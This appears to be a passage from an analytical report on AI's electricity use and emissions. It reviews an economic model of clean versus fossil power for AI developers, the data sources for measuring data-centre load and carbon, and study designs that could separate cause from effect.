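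Gui and Dai find that in Instance B, costs must fall by at least 14% before the planner provides more clean power inside the trap than it otherwise would. By the same equations, a fully clean frontier requires a cost reduction of about 24% in Instance B, compared with 82% in Instance A.

#### Competing developers

When two developers compete, each first chooses a capability and then a price. If their models are equally capable, competition drives the price to zero and neither can pay its electricity bill, so they try to offer different capabilities. If the weaker model is worth half as much to customers as the stronger one, the leader's revenue is about 65% of what a monopolist with the stronger model would earn, and the follower's is about 8% of that amount. Lower revenue makes both developers more sensitive to energy costs.

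Gui and Dai couldn't solve this version exactly, so they used numerical experiments. In a small market, only one developer survives. In a medium-sized one, at least one developer runs entirely on clean power. With Instance A's other values and d₀ at 10 billion tonnes, both developers are in the trap once the market is worth more than $170.5 billion. Their measure of market size, American AI investment, reached $286 billion in 2025, so competition alone probably wouldn't make frontier AI clean.

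#### Intermittent supply

In the basic model, clean power is always available. In this extension, it is fully available with probability p, and fossil power replaces it the rest of the time. As a result, an active developer always causes some emissions under market-led scaling.

Under resource-led scaling, more clean capacity can increase emissions. Suppose clean power in Instance C is available 80% of the time. The average price of electricity is then $81 per megawatt-hour, and with plenty of clean capacity the developer uses 27 TWh. Fossil plants supply 5.4 TWh of that, nearly four times the 1.4 TWh the developer would use with no clean power. Clean power would have to be available about 98% of the time to avoid an increase in emissions.

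Gui and Dai take their clean-power prices from contracts that match 80% of consumption hour by hour, but their basic model counts that power as entirely carbon-free. Batteries and flexible demand could cover the remaining 20%, at a cost. If each unit of capacity delivers only 0.8 units of dependable power, the last unit of clean supply costs 35% more.

#### A profit-seeking utility

In the fourth extension, a utility decides how much clean capacity to build, and the planner can only offer a subsidy, s, for each unit of clean electricity. The utility sells at a fixed price, p_r, and keeps building until:

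V′(y) = p_r − c_r + s

The main results hold if the planner can afford a large enough subsidy. Under resource-led scaling, a higher limit on the subsidy lets AI become fully clean at a lower d₀. Under market-led scaling, a higher limit makes frontier AI cleaner but can also make the trap start earlier. If the limit is so low that the utility can't reach the threshold for the jump, AI stays small and clean.

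### How reliable is the value elasticity?

The two kinds of scaling differ only in whether λ exceeds 1 + α, and the data can hardly show whether it does. Gui and Dai estimated λ for each region from three data points, comparing AI investment with the best MMMU score in 2023, 2024 and 2025. For the United States, the 95% confidence interval runs from −19.3 to 26.2. They estimated α from a single year's data for three regions, and the interval for 1 + α runs from −2.9 to 7.8.

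The measure also overstates λ, because some of the growth in investment came from AI finding more customers. Estimates based on AI prices still classify the United States as market-led, but they reverse the classifications of China and the EU. Gui and Dai therefore caution that current data can't determine how to classify China and the EU, and they treat the instances as scenarios. Instances B and C are best read as examples of a mechanism and provide little information about Chinese or European policy.

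The result for Instance A hardly depends on λ. The developer chooses the frontier on fossil power whenever λ is above about 0.65, because the market is worth nearly four times the electricity bill. Instance B is much more fragile, and the jump to fossil power would disappear if its market were 5% smaller.

Its fossil price matters just as much. Gui and Dai's price of $151 per megawatt-hour includes a $32 charge for the risk that grid prices will vary. Without that charge, frontier AI would make a small profit on fossil power alone, and the developer would go straight to the frontier as in Instance A.

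### Adding the cost of hardware

Gui and Dai note that c_r and c_f could stand for the full cost of computing, but their figures include only electricity, a small part of that cost. Epoch AI's cost estimate for a typical 1 GW site implies that the other costs total about $1,115 per megawatt-hour used.

Adding that amount to both prices in Instance C raises the fossil cost from $146 to $1,261 and the clean cost from $65 to $1,180. Clean power used to be 55% cheaper and is now 6% cheaper. The growth in energy use when the developer switches from the fossil to the clean price depends only on the ratio of the two:

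growth in energy use = (c_f/c_r)^((1 + α)/(1 + α − λ))

The exponent is 5.07, so energy use grows by 40% instead of sixtyfold. Customers would have to value AI more highly than Gui and Dai assume to pay for the hardware at all, but a larger market doesn't change the 40% increase unless capability reaches its limit of 1. The adaptation pathway still works in the same direction but loses most of its strength.

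Under market-led scaling, capability follows clean supply over some range only if c_r/c_f is below (1 + α)/λ, which is 0.77 in Instance B. The ratio is 0.32 when only electricity is counted, but including hardware raises it to 0.92 and the range disappears. Clean power could then determine whether the developer builds at all only if profits were very close to zero.

Instance A also needs a larger market once hardware is included, because hardware would add $363 billion a year to the cost of the frontier, more than three times the value of the AI. That value is based on private investment in 2024 and may be far below what companies expect to earn eventually. If revenue covers the hardware, the main conclusion for Instance A becomes stronger, since a developer who can afford the chips won't give up the frontier to save on electricity.

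### Is clean power cheaper but scarce?

Current contract prices contradict the assumption that clean power is always cheaper. pv magazine's *Uncertainty looms as U.S. solar PPA prices climb for second straight quarter* (2026) gives solar prices of $49 per megawatt-hour in Texas, $81 in PJM and $115 in New England. Instance A assumes $50 for clean power and $88 for fossil power. At the PJM price, the planner would provide almost no clean power, and at the New England price, the developer wouldn't choose clean power without a subsidy.

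PV Tech's *Solar PPA prices in Q1 2026 fall in Europe, rise in North America* (2026) reports that the average price in American solar power purchase agreements was $64.49 in early 2026, and that wind cost almost $15 more. The average solar price then fell by 4.8%, according to LevelTen Energy's *LevelTen North American PPA Price Index, Q2 2026* (2026). LevelTen, which runs a marketplace for these contracts, still expects prices to rise, because most projects that hadn't qualified for federal tax credits by 4 July 2026 no longer can. A federal permitting bottleneck has also nearly stopped new wind development.

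European contracts that combine renewables with storage average €71.58 per megawatt-hour, according to TaiyangNews' *Europe Solar PPA Prices Rise In Q2 2026 As US Market Softens* (2026). That is about $81 at the exchange rate Gui and Dai use. At that price, Instance C's developer would use 27 TWh instead of 83.

#### The cost of building more

Instance A's clean share of 0.6% depends heavily on how fast V(y) rises. Gui and Dai estimated its steepness from four Chinese solar projects. Most of the increase comes from one project, whose solar cost they had to infer from a combined wind and solar budget. Extending the curve to all 325.6 TWh gives a marginal cost of $469 per megawatt-hour. If the cost stayed at $66, below the $84 that clean power is worth, the planner would meet the developer's entire demand with clean power.

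The calculation also seems to count some costs twice. The price of a clean power contract normally covers building the plant, but the planner pays V(y) as well. Treating the contract payment as income for the plant's builder raises the clean share to 2.5%, which is still far below what large AI companies already buy. The prediction that the developer goes to the frontier doesn't depend on V(y), so neither change affects it.

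#### If fossil power is scarce too

Unlimited fossil power is a poor assumption when grid connections and gas turbines take years to obtain. If the developer in Instance A can get only 100 TWh of fossil power a year, it uses all the electricity available because it still wants to reach the frontier. More clean power then adds computing without replacing fossil power, and emissions stay at 37 million tonnes until total supply reaches 325.6 TWh.

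This gives the planner a much stronger reason to build, because each extra unit of clean power now raises capability. Even on Gui and Dai's steep cost curve, the benefit exceeds the cost up to the frontier. The planner would supply about 226 TWh, or 69% of the developer's electricity. Gui and Dai's finding that clean power doesn't ensure clean AI still holds, but their prediction of very low clean investment no longer does.

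### How much electricity is AI's?

Gui and Dai based k on the electricity use of all data centres and acknowledge that AI is only one of their workloads. By the IEA's figures, AI-focused sites used roughly a third of that electricity in 2025. If k were a third as large, energy would cost much less relative to the value of AI. The developer in Instance C would then choose the frontier even on fossil power. The planner would still provide about 39 TWh of clean power, but that would cover only 37% of demand, and the adaptation pathway would no longer exist. The developer in Instance A would still choose the frontier.

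### One period and a limit on capability

Capability can't exceed 1 in the model, and under market-led scaling only that limit stops the developer. If the limit rose to 1.2 in Instance A, energy use would grow by 57% and profit would double. Real systems keep growing, and Epoch AI found that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. In practice, chips, money or power supply would set the limit, but the model doesn't include shortages of any of them. A higher limit wouldn't affect Instance C, where capability stops at 0.585.

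The size of the adaptation benefit is also doubtful. Deloitte's *AI for infrastructure resilience* estimates that AI could prevent 15% of the damage that natural disasters do to infrastructure by 2050, saving about $70 billion a year worldwide. Gui and Dai apply the 15% to all climate damage today. In Instance C, frontier AI would save $76 billion a year at a d₀ of 5.3 billion tonnes, more than Deloitte expects for the whole world in 2050. If AI prevented only 1.5% of damage, d₀ would have to reach 53 billion tonnes before the planner provided the full 83 TWh. AI in Instance C would still be clean, but concern about the climate would expand it much less.

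The adaptation trap would be a reinforcing loop if AI's emissions worsened the climate enough to make AI emit more. The model covers only one period, so it can't follow that process, but judging by its numbers, AI's emissions would probably have very little effect on the climate. Raising the atmospheric concentration of CO2 by one part per million takes about 7.8 billion tonnes, which Instance A's AI would need about 65 years to emit and Instance B's about 160. Once Instance B is in the trap, a worse climate doesn't increase its emissions either, because capability is already at its limit and the planner's investment no longer changes. Nearly all of the increase in d₀ needed to cross the threshold would therefore come from the rest of the economy.

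## Data for measuring the links

Gui and Dai had too little data to estimate their value elasticity reliably, and data are also scarce for the other links between AI investment and emissions. AI companies know how much they spend on each site and how much electricity it uses, but they publish little of this, so researchers piece the figures together from sales reports, surveys, permits and satellite images.

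### Compute and its use

No government publishes a count of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates quarterly sales from chip makers' accounts and other public reports, usually within a few months. Its estimates are the best public measure of growth in compute, but a chip may be sold months before there is a data center to install it in.

Sales figures also leave out where the chips went. Xie and colleagues cite carbon intensities that range from 7 g/kWh in Sweden to 554 g/kWh in Poland. Chips that use 1 TWh a year would therefore cause 7,000 tonnes of emissions in Sweden and 554,000 tonnes in Poland.

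Token counts measure use more directly. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, publishes counts for each model almost immediately. The counts leave out people who use a chatbot through its own website or app and, like other token counts, mix large and small models.

OpenRouter's customers can also switch models within minutes. Suppose the price of one model halves and its weekly use triples from 100 billion to 300 billion tokens, while use of its rivals falls from 900 billion to 750 billion. Demand for that model looks very sensitive to price, but total use, which matters more for modelling the feedback loops, has risen by only 5%.

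### Electricity

Large technology companies usually report their electricity use once a year, several months after the year ends, and rarely separate AI from their other work. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes these disclosures as inconsistent and often incomplete. Some companies leave out training, and some report the median energy per request, although calculating total energy use requires the mean. If nine short requests use 0.3 watt-hours each and one long reasoning task uses 30, the median is 0.3 watt-hours and the mean is about 3.3.

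Many data centres belong to specialist developers who lease them to technology companies. Tanner and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to say who is responsible for the electricity. Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead* found that owners' published figures don't always include the biggest source of their data centres' emissions.

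The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys utilities and grid operators. It publishes hourly electricity demand for each grid area within about a day, and monthly electricity sales for each state about two months later. In its sales figures, it counts most data centres as commercial customers, along with shops, offices and hospitals. A jump in a state's commercial sales may suggest that data centres are growing, but it can't show by how much.

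The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their total energy use, water use and renewable energy use every year, among other figures. The European Commission publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The rules don't separate AI from other computing, and neither do the international standards for data-centre efficiency. Tanner and colleagues report that a working group of the engineering association IEEE is developing a standard that would separate them.

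Utilities have the best data because they meter large customers at least every hour, but they treat the readings as confidential. Without those readings, even world totals remain uncertain. A United Nations University report, described in WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*, puts data-centre consumption in 2025 at 448 TWh, 37 TWh less than the IEA's estimate. The difference is about half the growth the IEA estimates for that year.

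### Carbon

Large American fossil-fuel plants monitor their CO2 emissions every hour, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the readings after each quarter. Researchers can combine them with the EIA's hourly generation data to estimate a grid's average carbon intensity. Estimating its marginal carbon intensity requires an additional model.

The EPA also publishes eGRID, a database of power plants' annual output and emissions, with averages for states and grid regions. It appears one to two years late, which matters most where the grid is changing quickly. Xie and colleagues cite figures showing that Britain's carbon intensity fell from 419 to 124 g/kWh in a decade. At that rate, a two-year-old emission factor is about 28% too high. In India, where intensity fell by only 9% in a decade, the same delay causes an error of about 2%.

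US emissions reporting may soon become less complete. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program for nearly all the industries it covers. Researchers would still have two ways to calculate grid emissions, because a separate law on acid rain requires power plants to report hourly emissions readings, and the EIA collects data on the fuel the plants burn.

On-site gas plants are a bigger gap in the data, because the acid-rain rules mainly cover generating units above 25 MW that sell electricity, and many data centres are installing smaller engines or plants with no grid connection. Xie and colleagues expect on-site plants to supply 20% of the electricity for American AI data centres by 2030. They want governments to make owners disclose these plants' capacity, fuel use and emissions.

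### Capital, prices and connection queues

Listed companies publish their capital expenditure about a month after each quarter, but they don't separate AI from other spending. Amazon's total, for example, includes warehouses. Company accounts can also omit AI investment. In the $50 billion Anthropic plan, separate companies borrow the money and own the chips and buildings, so much of the spending won't appear as Anthropic's capital expenditure. Press announcements can lead to double counting, because an AI developer, a cloud company and a builder may each announce the same site.

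Grid operators publish wholesale prices for thousands of locations within minutes or hours, but the price a data centre pays depends on a contract that is usually secret.

Connection queues give the earliest sign of new demand but exaggerate it the most. A developer may ask several utilities to connect the same project and then build wherever it gets power first. If each project in a 60 GW queue appears three times, the queue holds only 20 GW of separate projects, and if developers finish half of those, 10 GW will open. AEP Ohio's list shrank after the utility required financial commitments, probably in part because developers dropped duplicate requests.

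| Quantity | Source | Coverage | Typical delay | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Epoch AI's chip sales | Leading AI chips, worldwide | A few months | Leaves out location and whether chips are running |
| Use | OpenRouter token counts | Requests through one service | About a day | Leaves out direct use and mixes large and small models |
| Electricity, by company | Company reports | Whole company | Six months or more | AI is not separate, and treatment of leased sites varies |
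| Electricity, US | EIA surveys | Utilities and grid areas | A day to several months | Data centres are part of commercial demand |
| Electricity, EU | Mandatory reports | Sites of 500 kW or more | About a year | Only totals are public |
| Carbon, hourly | EPA plant monitors | Larger fossil units that sell power | One quarter | Leaves out many on-site plants |
| Carbon, annual | eGRID | US grid plants | One to two years | Gives averages, not the effect of new load |
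| Electricity price | Grid operators | Wholesale markets | Minutes to hours | Contract prices are secret |
| Investment | Company accounts | Listed companies | About a month | AI is not separate, and project companies are missing |
| Future demand | Connection queues | Requests to one utility or grid | Weeks to months | One project can appear several times |

### Identifying AI data centres from public evidence

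Since company totals don't separate out AI, some researchers start from individual data centers, but their counts differ. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* uses a commercial list of about 6,700 worldwide, while Xie and colleagues count 9,946. The second count uses a method from an earlier paper by Xiaoyu Xie and Sangwon Suh, who collected more than 27,000 pieces of public evidence, including permits, utility records and company announcements, and merged entries that described the same site.

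Xie and Suh then looked for proof that a site runs AI, such as a report of the chips installed there. They checked 2,280 records on 451 promising candidates and found sufficient proof for 181. The other sites might run AI that their operators haven't disclosed, so Xie and Suh treat them as unknown. An ordinary classifier would learn from examples of both AI and non-AI sites. If it counted every site without proof as non-AI, it would learn to recognise whether operators publicise their AI use as much as whether sites run AI.

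They instead used positive-unlabelled learning, which needs only confirmed examples and a group of unknowns. The classifier is a set of decision trees, each of which asks a series of yes-or-no questions and corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The questions concern a site's size, power capacity, cooling system and power per rack of servers. AI sites tend to pack more power into each rack and often use liquid cooling. Xie and Suh turned the most useful combinations of answers into simple rules and tested them on companies that the classifier had not seen:

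enrichment = share of proven AI sites among those a rule selects ÷ share among all sites tested

If 2% of all sites have proof of running AI and 12% of the sites a rule selects do, the rule's enrichment is 6. The rule finds AI sites much better than chance, but nobody knows how many of the other 88% of selected sites also run AI.

For sites near the borderline, Xie and Suh repeated the classification 5,000 times with small changes to the evidence. A site that counted as AI in 3,000 of these runs gets a weight of 0.6, so 60% of its electricity goes into the AI total. The weight reflects the strength of the evidence, not how much of the site's work is AI, so a confirmed site gets a weight of 1 even if half its servers host ordinary websites.

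#### Estimating each site's electricity use

The electricity estimate starts with the best available evidence of a site's power. If nobody has reported it, Xie and colleagues work it out from the number of racks, the floor area or the number of chips:

annual electricity = 8,760 hours × power × share expected to be built × share in service so far × average load × overhead

Suppose a site will have 2,000 racks at 40 kW each when finished, or 80 MW of computing equipment. It is in the second year of a four-year expansion, so half the racks are in service. At an average load of 70% and a cooling overhead factor of 1.2, the site uses 0.29 TWh a year.

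By this method, AI data centres had 13.8 GW of capacity in 2024 and used about 47% of the electricity they would have used at full power all year. The estimate helps locate demand, but it can't show how demand responds to prices because the average load is an assumption. If a site cut its consumption by a fifth when electricity became expensive, the estimate would stay the same.

#### What satellite images add

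Satellite images can show whether announced projects are being built. The IEA's images from early 2026 showed no site work at most of the on-site gas projects planned in the United States. An inventory based on announcements would list all of them, although it could discount the early ones, as Xie and colleagues do. Images can also date each stage of construction to within weeks, whereas a press release may give only a target year.

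Epoch AI estimates the power of the largest sites from their visible cooling equipment. This gives a limit on their load but not their actual consumption, because a photograph of a roof doesn't show what the servers inside are doing. The best inventory would use documents to find projects, images to check construction, and meter readings to measure electricity use.

### The Harvard study of 403 data centres

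In November 2026 a team led by Gianluca Guidi at Harvard published estimates for 403 US hyperscale data centres, the largest class. Dominici (2026), a team member, describes in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* how the team built the list and checked every site against satellite images. The team's list started from a commercial database, according to National Geographic's *The Most Powerful Data Centers Use as Much Electricity as an Entire State* (2026). The team estimated each site's electricity use from its size, under several assumptions about how hard it was running, and used EPA data to assign it the average emissions of its regional grid.

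Edwards (2026), in *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, reports that the sites used 68 to 99 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025. The central estimate of 82 TWh is 1.8% of US consumption and an average of 23 MW per site. Emissions were 25.7 million tonnes of CO2, with a range of 21 to 31 million. Fossil fuels supplied about 54% of the electricity, nuclear plants 21% and renewables the rest.

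The 142 sites in Virginia used about 21 TWh of electricity. Those in Oregon used 11 TWh, Ohio 9 TWh and Iowa 7 TWh, so these four states account for nearly 60% of the total electricity use. According to Dominici, electricity in Wyoming was more than twice as carbon-intensive as electricity in Oregon.

The previous estimate in a scientific journal, for 2018, was 23 TWh of electricity use and 10.5 million tonnes of emissions. Electricity use therefore rose 3.6-fold and emissions 2.4-fold, which implies that carbon intensity fell by 31%, from about 457 to 313 g/kWh. Some of that fall may be because the two studies used different lists of sites.

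The Harvard figures are a good estimate of how much of the grid's existing emissions to attribute to these sites. They don't show how far emissions would fall if the sites closed, which depends on marginal carbon intensity. The sites are also selected by size rather than AI use, so the figures include many ordinary cloud services and omit smaller data centres. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate of 176 TWh for all American data centres in 2023, more than twice the Harvard total.

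#### Shares of state electricity sales

The share is much higher in some states than the national 1.8%. *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that hyperscale sites account for 10% or more of the electricity sold in at least four states. Each state's share is the sites' estimated use divided by utilities' sales in that state, so any error in the estimate affects the share. If the central share is 10%, the Harvard range for how hard sites run would give a share between 8% and 12%. Power that sites generate themselves also raises the share, because it counts toward their use but not toward utilities' sales.

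State-level data are a poor measure of how data centres affect electricity prices, because the areas in which prices form don't follow state borders. Virginia belongs to PJM, a regional market that supplies roughly 800 TWh a year, so the state's hyperscale sites account for less than 3% of the market's demand. The price loop depends on data centres' share of demand in the area where prices form. That area may be all of PJM in a mild month, but only a small part of Virginia when the power lines into that part are full.

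### Why correlations mislead

Companies choose where to build, so better data alone wouldn't show how strong each link is. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used language models to extract the reasons for these choices from company reports, policy documents and news coverage. They found that AI data centres cluster where electricity is cheap, renewable resources are plentiful and the climate is cool. Google and Meta favour places with a lot of renewable power, while Microsoft and Oracle follow tax incentives and favourable rules. Company reports may present the companies' motives too favourably, but it is hard to dispute that companies choose sites deliberately.

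A comparison of regions could then suggest that data centres make electricity cheaper or cleaner, even if they do the opposite. Two equations show how large the error can be:

L = u − a × P

P = b × L + v

L is the percentage change in a region's data-centre load, and P is the percentage change in its electricity price. The number a measures how strongly companies avoid expensive regions, and b measures how much their load raises the price. The term u represents other causes of load growth, such as a popular new model, and v represents other causes of price changes, such as the cost of gas.

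If u and v are unrelated, a simple regression of price on load gives:

slope = (b × U − a × V) ÷ (U + a² × V)

U and V are the variances of u and v. Suppose 1% more load raises the price by 0.1%, a 1% higher price reduces a region's load by 2%, and the variances are equal. Data centres raise prices in this example, but the regression slope is (0.1 − 2) ÷ (1 + 4) = −0.38, as if 1% more load lowered the price by 0.38%. The slope would reach zero only if U were 20 times as large as V.

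The loop gain is −*a* × *b*, or −0.2 for this region. It would be much closer to zero worldwide, because a company that avoids one expensive region usually builds in another. A regional value of *a* therefore doesn't measure the effect of electricity prices on total AI investment.

Comparisons between years are hard to interpret because interest rates and the cost of grid equipment have risen since 2021, along with AI investment, electricity demand and electricity prices. The order of these changes doesn't show which caused which either, since PJM's capacity price responds to demand forecasts before a data centre opens.

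### Designs that could separate cause from effect

#### Event studies

An event study compares the days just before and after a sudden change, such as a data centre starting up or losing its grid connection. It can estimate which power plants respond and how the wholesale price moves while the set of plants stays the same.

The load has to be large enough to detect against the normal variation in fossil output. Suppose fossil output in a region varies by 300 MW from day to day, even after adjusting for weather and fuel prices. Averaging 100 independent days before a change and 100 after it leaves a standard error of about 42 MW, so a 100 MW response would just be detectable. A 10 MW response, closer to the load of Google's PaLM training run, would take 100 times as many days to detect. Hourly meter readings would also replace the guesses about training dates in both studies of fossil plants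 near AI sites.

#### Instruments

An instrument changes one quantity in the loop without directly affecting the other, like the interstate highway plan in the study of household bills. A late chip delivery could also be an instrument. Suppose a factory problem delays one type of chip, so the sites due to receive it draw 50 MW less than planned. If the wholesale price near them is $0.40 per megawatt-hour lower than near similar sites that received their chips, each megawatt of load raises the price by $0.008 per megawatt-hour.

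Measuring the effect of electricity prices on AI investment requires a different instrument from measuring the effect of load on prices. It must change electricity prices for reasons unrelated to AI. A rise in gas prices raises electricity prices more in regions that rely on gas, so researchers could test whether AI investment falls more there. But higher gas prices also raise the cost of on-site gas plants, so this test would overstate the effect of grid prices.

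#### Staggered openings

Data centres open at different times, so researchers can compare regions where one has just opened with regions where one will open later. Both kinds of region attracted a developer, so they are more alike than regions with and without data centres. emLab's *Mapping the environmental costs of U.S. data centers* projects 65 American openings a month between 2026 and 2030, up from 7 a month between 2010 and 2025. These will provide many more cases but leave fewer regions without a recent opening for comparison.

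The comparison must leave out regions where the effect of an earlier data centre is still growing. If prices rise by $1 a year for several years after a data centre opens, a region where one has just opened would see a $1 rise, but so would a region where one opened two years ago. Comparing the two would wrongly give an effect of zero.

This design works best for local effects, such as prices behind a full transmission line, power quality or the output of nearby plants. It can't measure a price increase common to all of PJM, because the increase cancels out when researchers compare one part of PJM with another.

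#### Power shortages and carbon

Researchers could measure the shortage loop by following projects after a utility stops making new connections, as AEP did in Ohio. Suppose ten projects of equal size were waiting. If three move to other states, five open late and two never open, the utility's region loses at least half of the planned capacity, but only a fifth is never built anywhere. Researchers can rarely follow projects this way using connection queues, because the queues don't identify the same project in two places.

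The effect of carbon intensity on AI investment is probably too small to measure this way. With the elasticity of −0.03 estimated earlier, a 10% rise in carbon intensity would cut investment by 0.3%. Companies revise their spending plans by far more than that within a year, so the cut couldn't be distinguished from changes with other causes. A careful study could still rule out a large effect, which would be enough to show that the loop is weak.

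### A minimum dataset for loop gain

Estimating loop gain requires data on the same sites at every step, from the decision to invest to the power system's response and back. The table lists the minimum data that would suffice.

| Data | Detail needed | Link it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Hourly for each site, with grid and on-site power separate | Load to price and emissions |
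| Computing capacity | Monthly for each site, with the share used for AI | Compute to electricity |
| Investment | Dates and amounts of commitments, delays and cancellations, with reasons | Price, shortage and carbon to investment |
| Connection requests | One identifier per project across all utilities, with dates requested and received | Shortage to investment |
| Power plants | Hourly output and emissions, and dates of orders and closures | Load to new plants and carbon intensity |
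| AI revenue | Quarterly for each company, with the amount of computing sold | Compute to revenue and investment |

The data would have to cover at least seven or eight years, because a gas turbine ordered today may not start running for more than five years. Data from a shorter period could be enough to measure the effect on prices but would miss much of the effect on which plants exist.

Errors in the links also combine. If a loop has four links and each elasticity has an independent error of 30%, the loop gain has an error of about 60%. For the revenue loop, an illustrative gain of 0.4 could then be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.64, and an initial 1% rise in investment would grow to between 1.2% and 2.8%. For the carbon loop, with a gain of about −0.005, even a tenfold error would change the result by only 5%. Data on revenue and power shortages should therefore take priority.

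### Objections to disclosure

Companies have commercial reasons to keep these data private. A competitor that knows a site draws 100 MW and that each chip needs about 2 kW, including cooling, can infer that the site has around 50,000 chips. It could also use hourly readings to tell when a large training run starts and stops. A developer that publishes its plans early may have to pay more for land, and its suppliers may charge more if they know its deadline.

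A public list of sites, grid connections and backup plants could help someone plan an attack, which is a good reason to keep technical drawings and the exact layout of power supplies secret. It is a weaker reason to hide a site's location or annual electricity use, since satellite images, permits and commercial databases already reveal most large sites.

Most of the commercial objections also weaken as the data ages. Publishing the data six months late would hide current training runs, and publishing only monthly totals would hide their exact timing. Companies could give the detailed records to a statistical agency, which could publish regional totals and let approved researchers use the records under confidentiality rules. The EU already collects annual figures from individual sites and could start by giving researchers access to them. Collecting hourly readings and investment dates would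 require new reporting rules.
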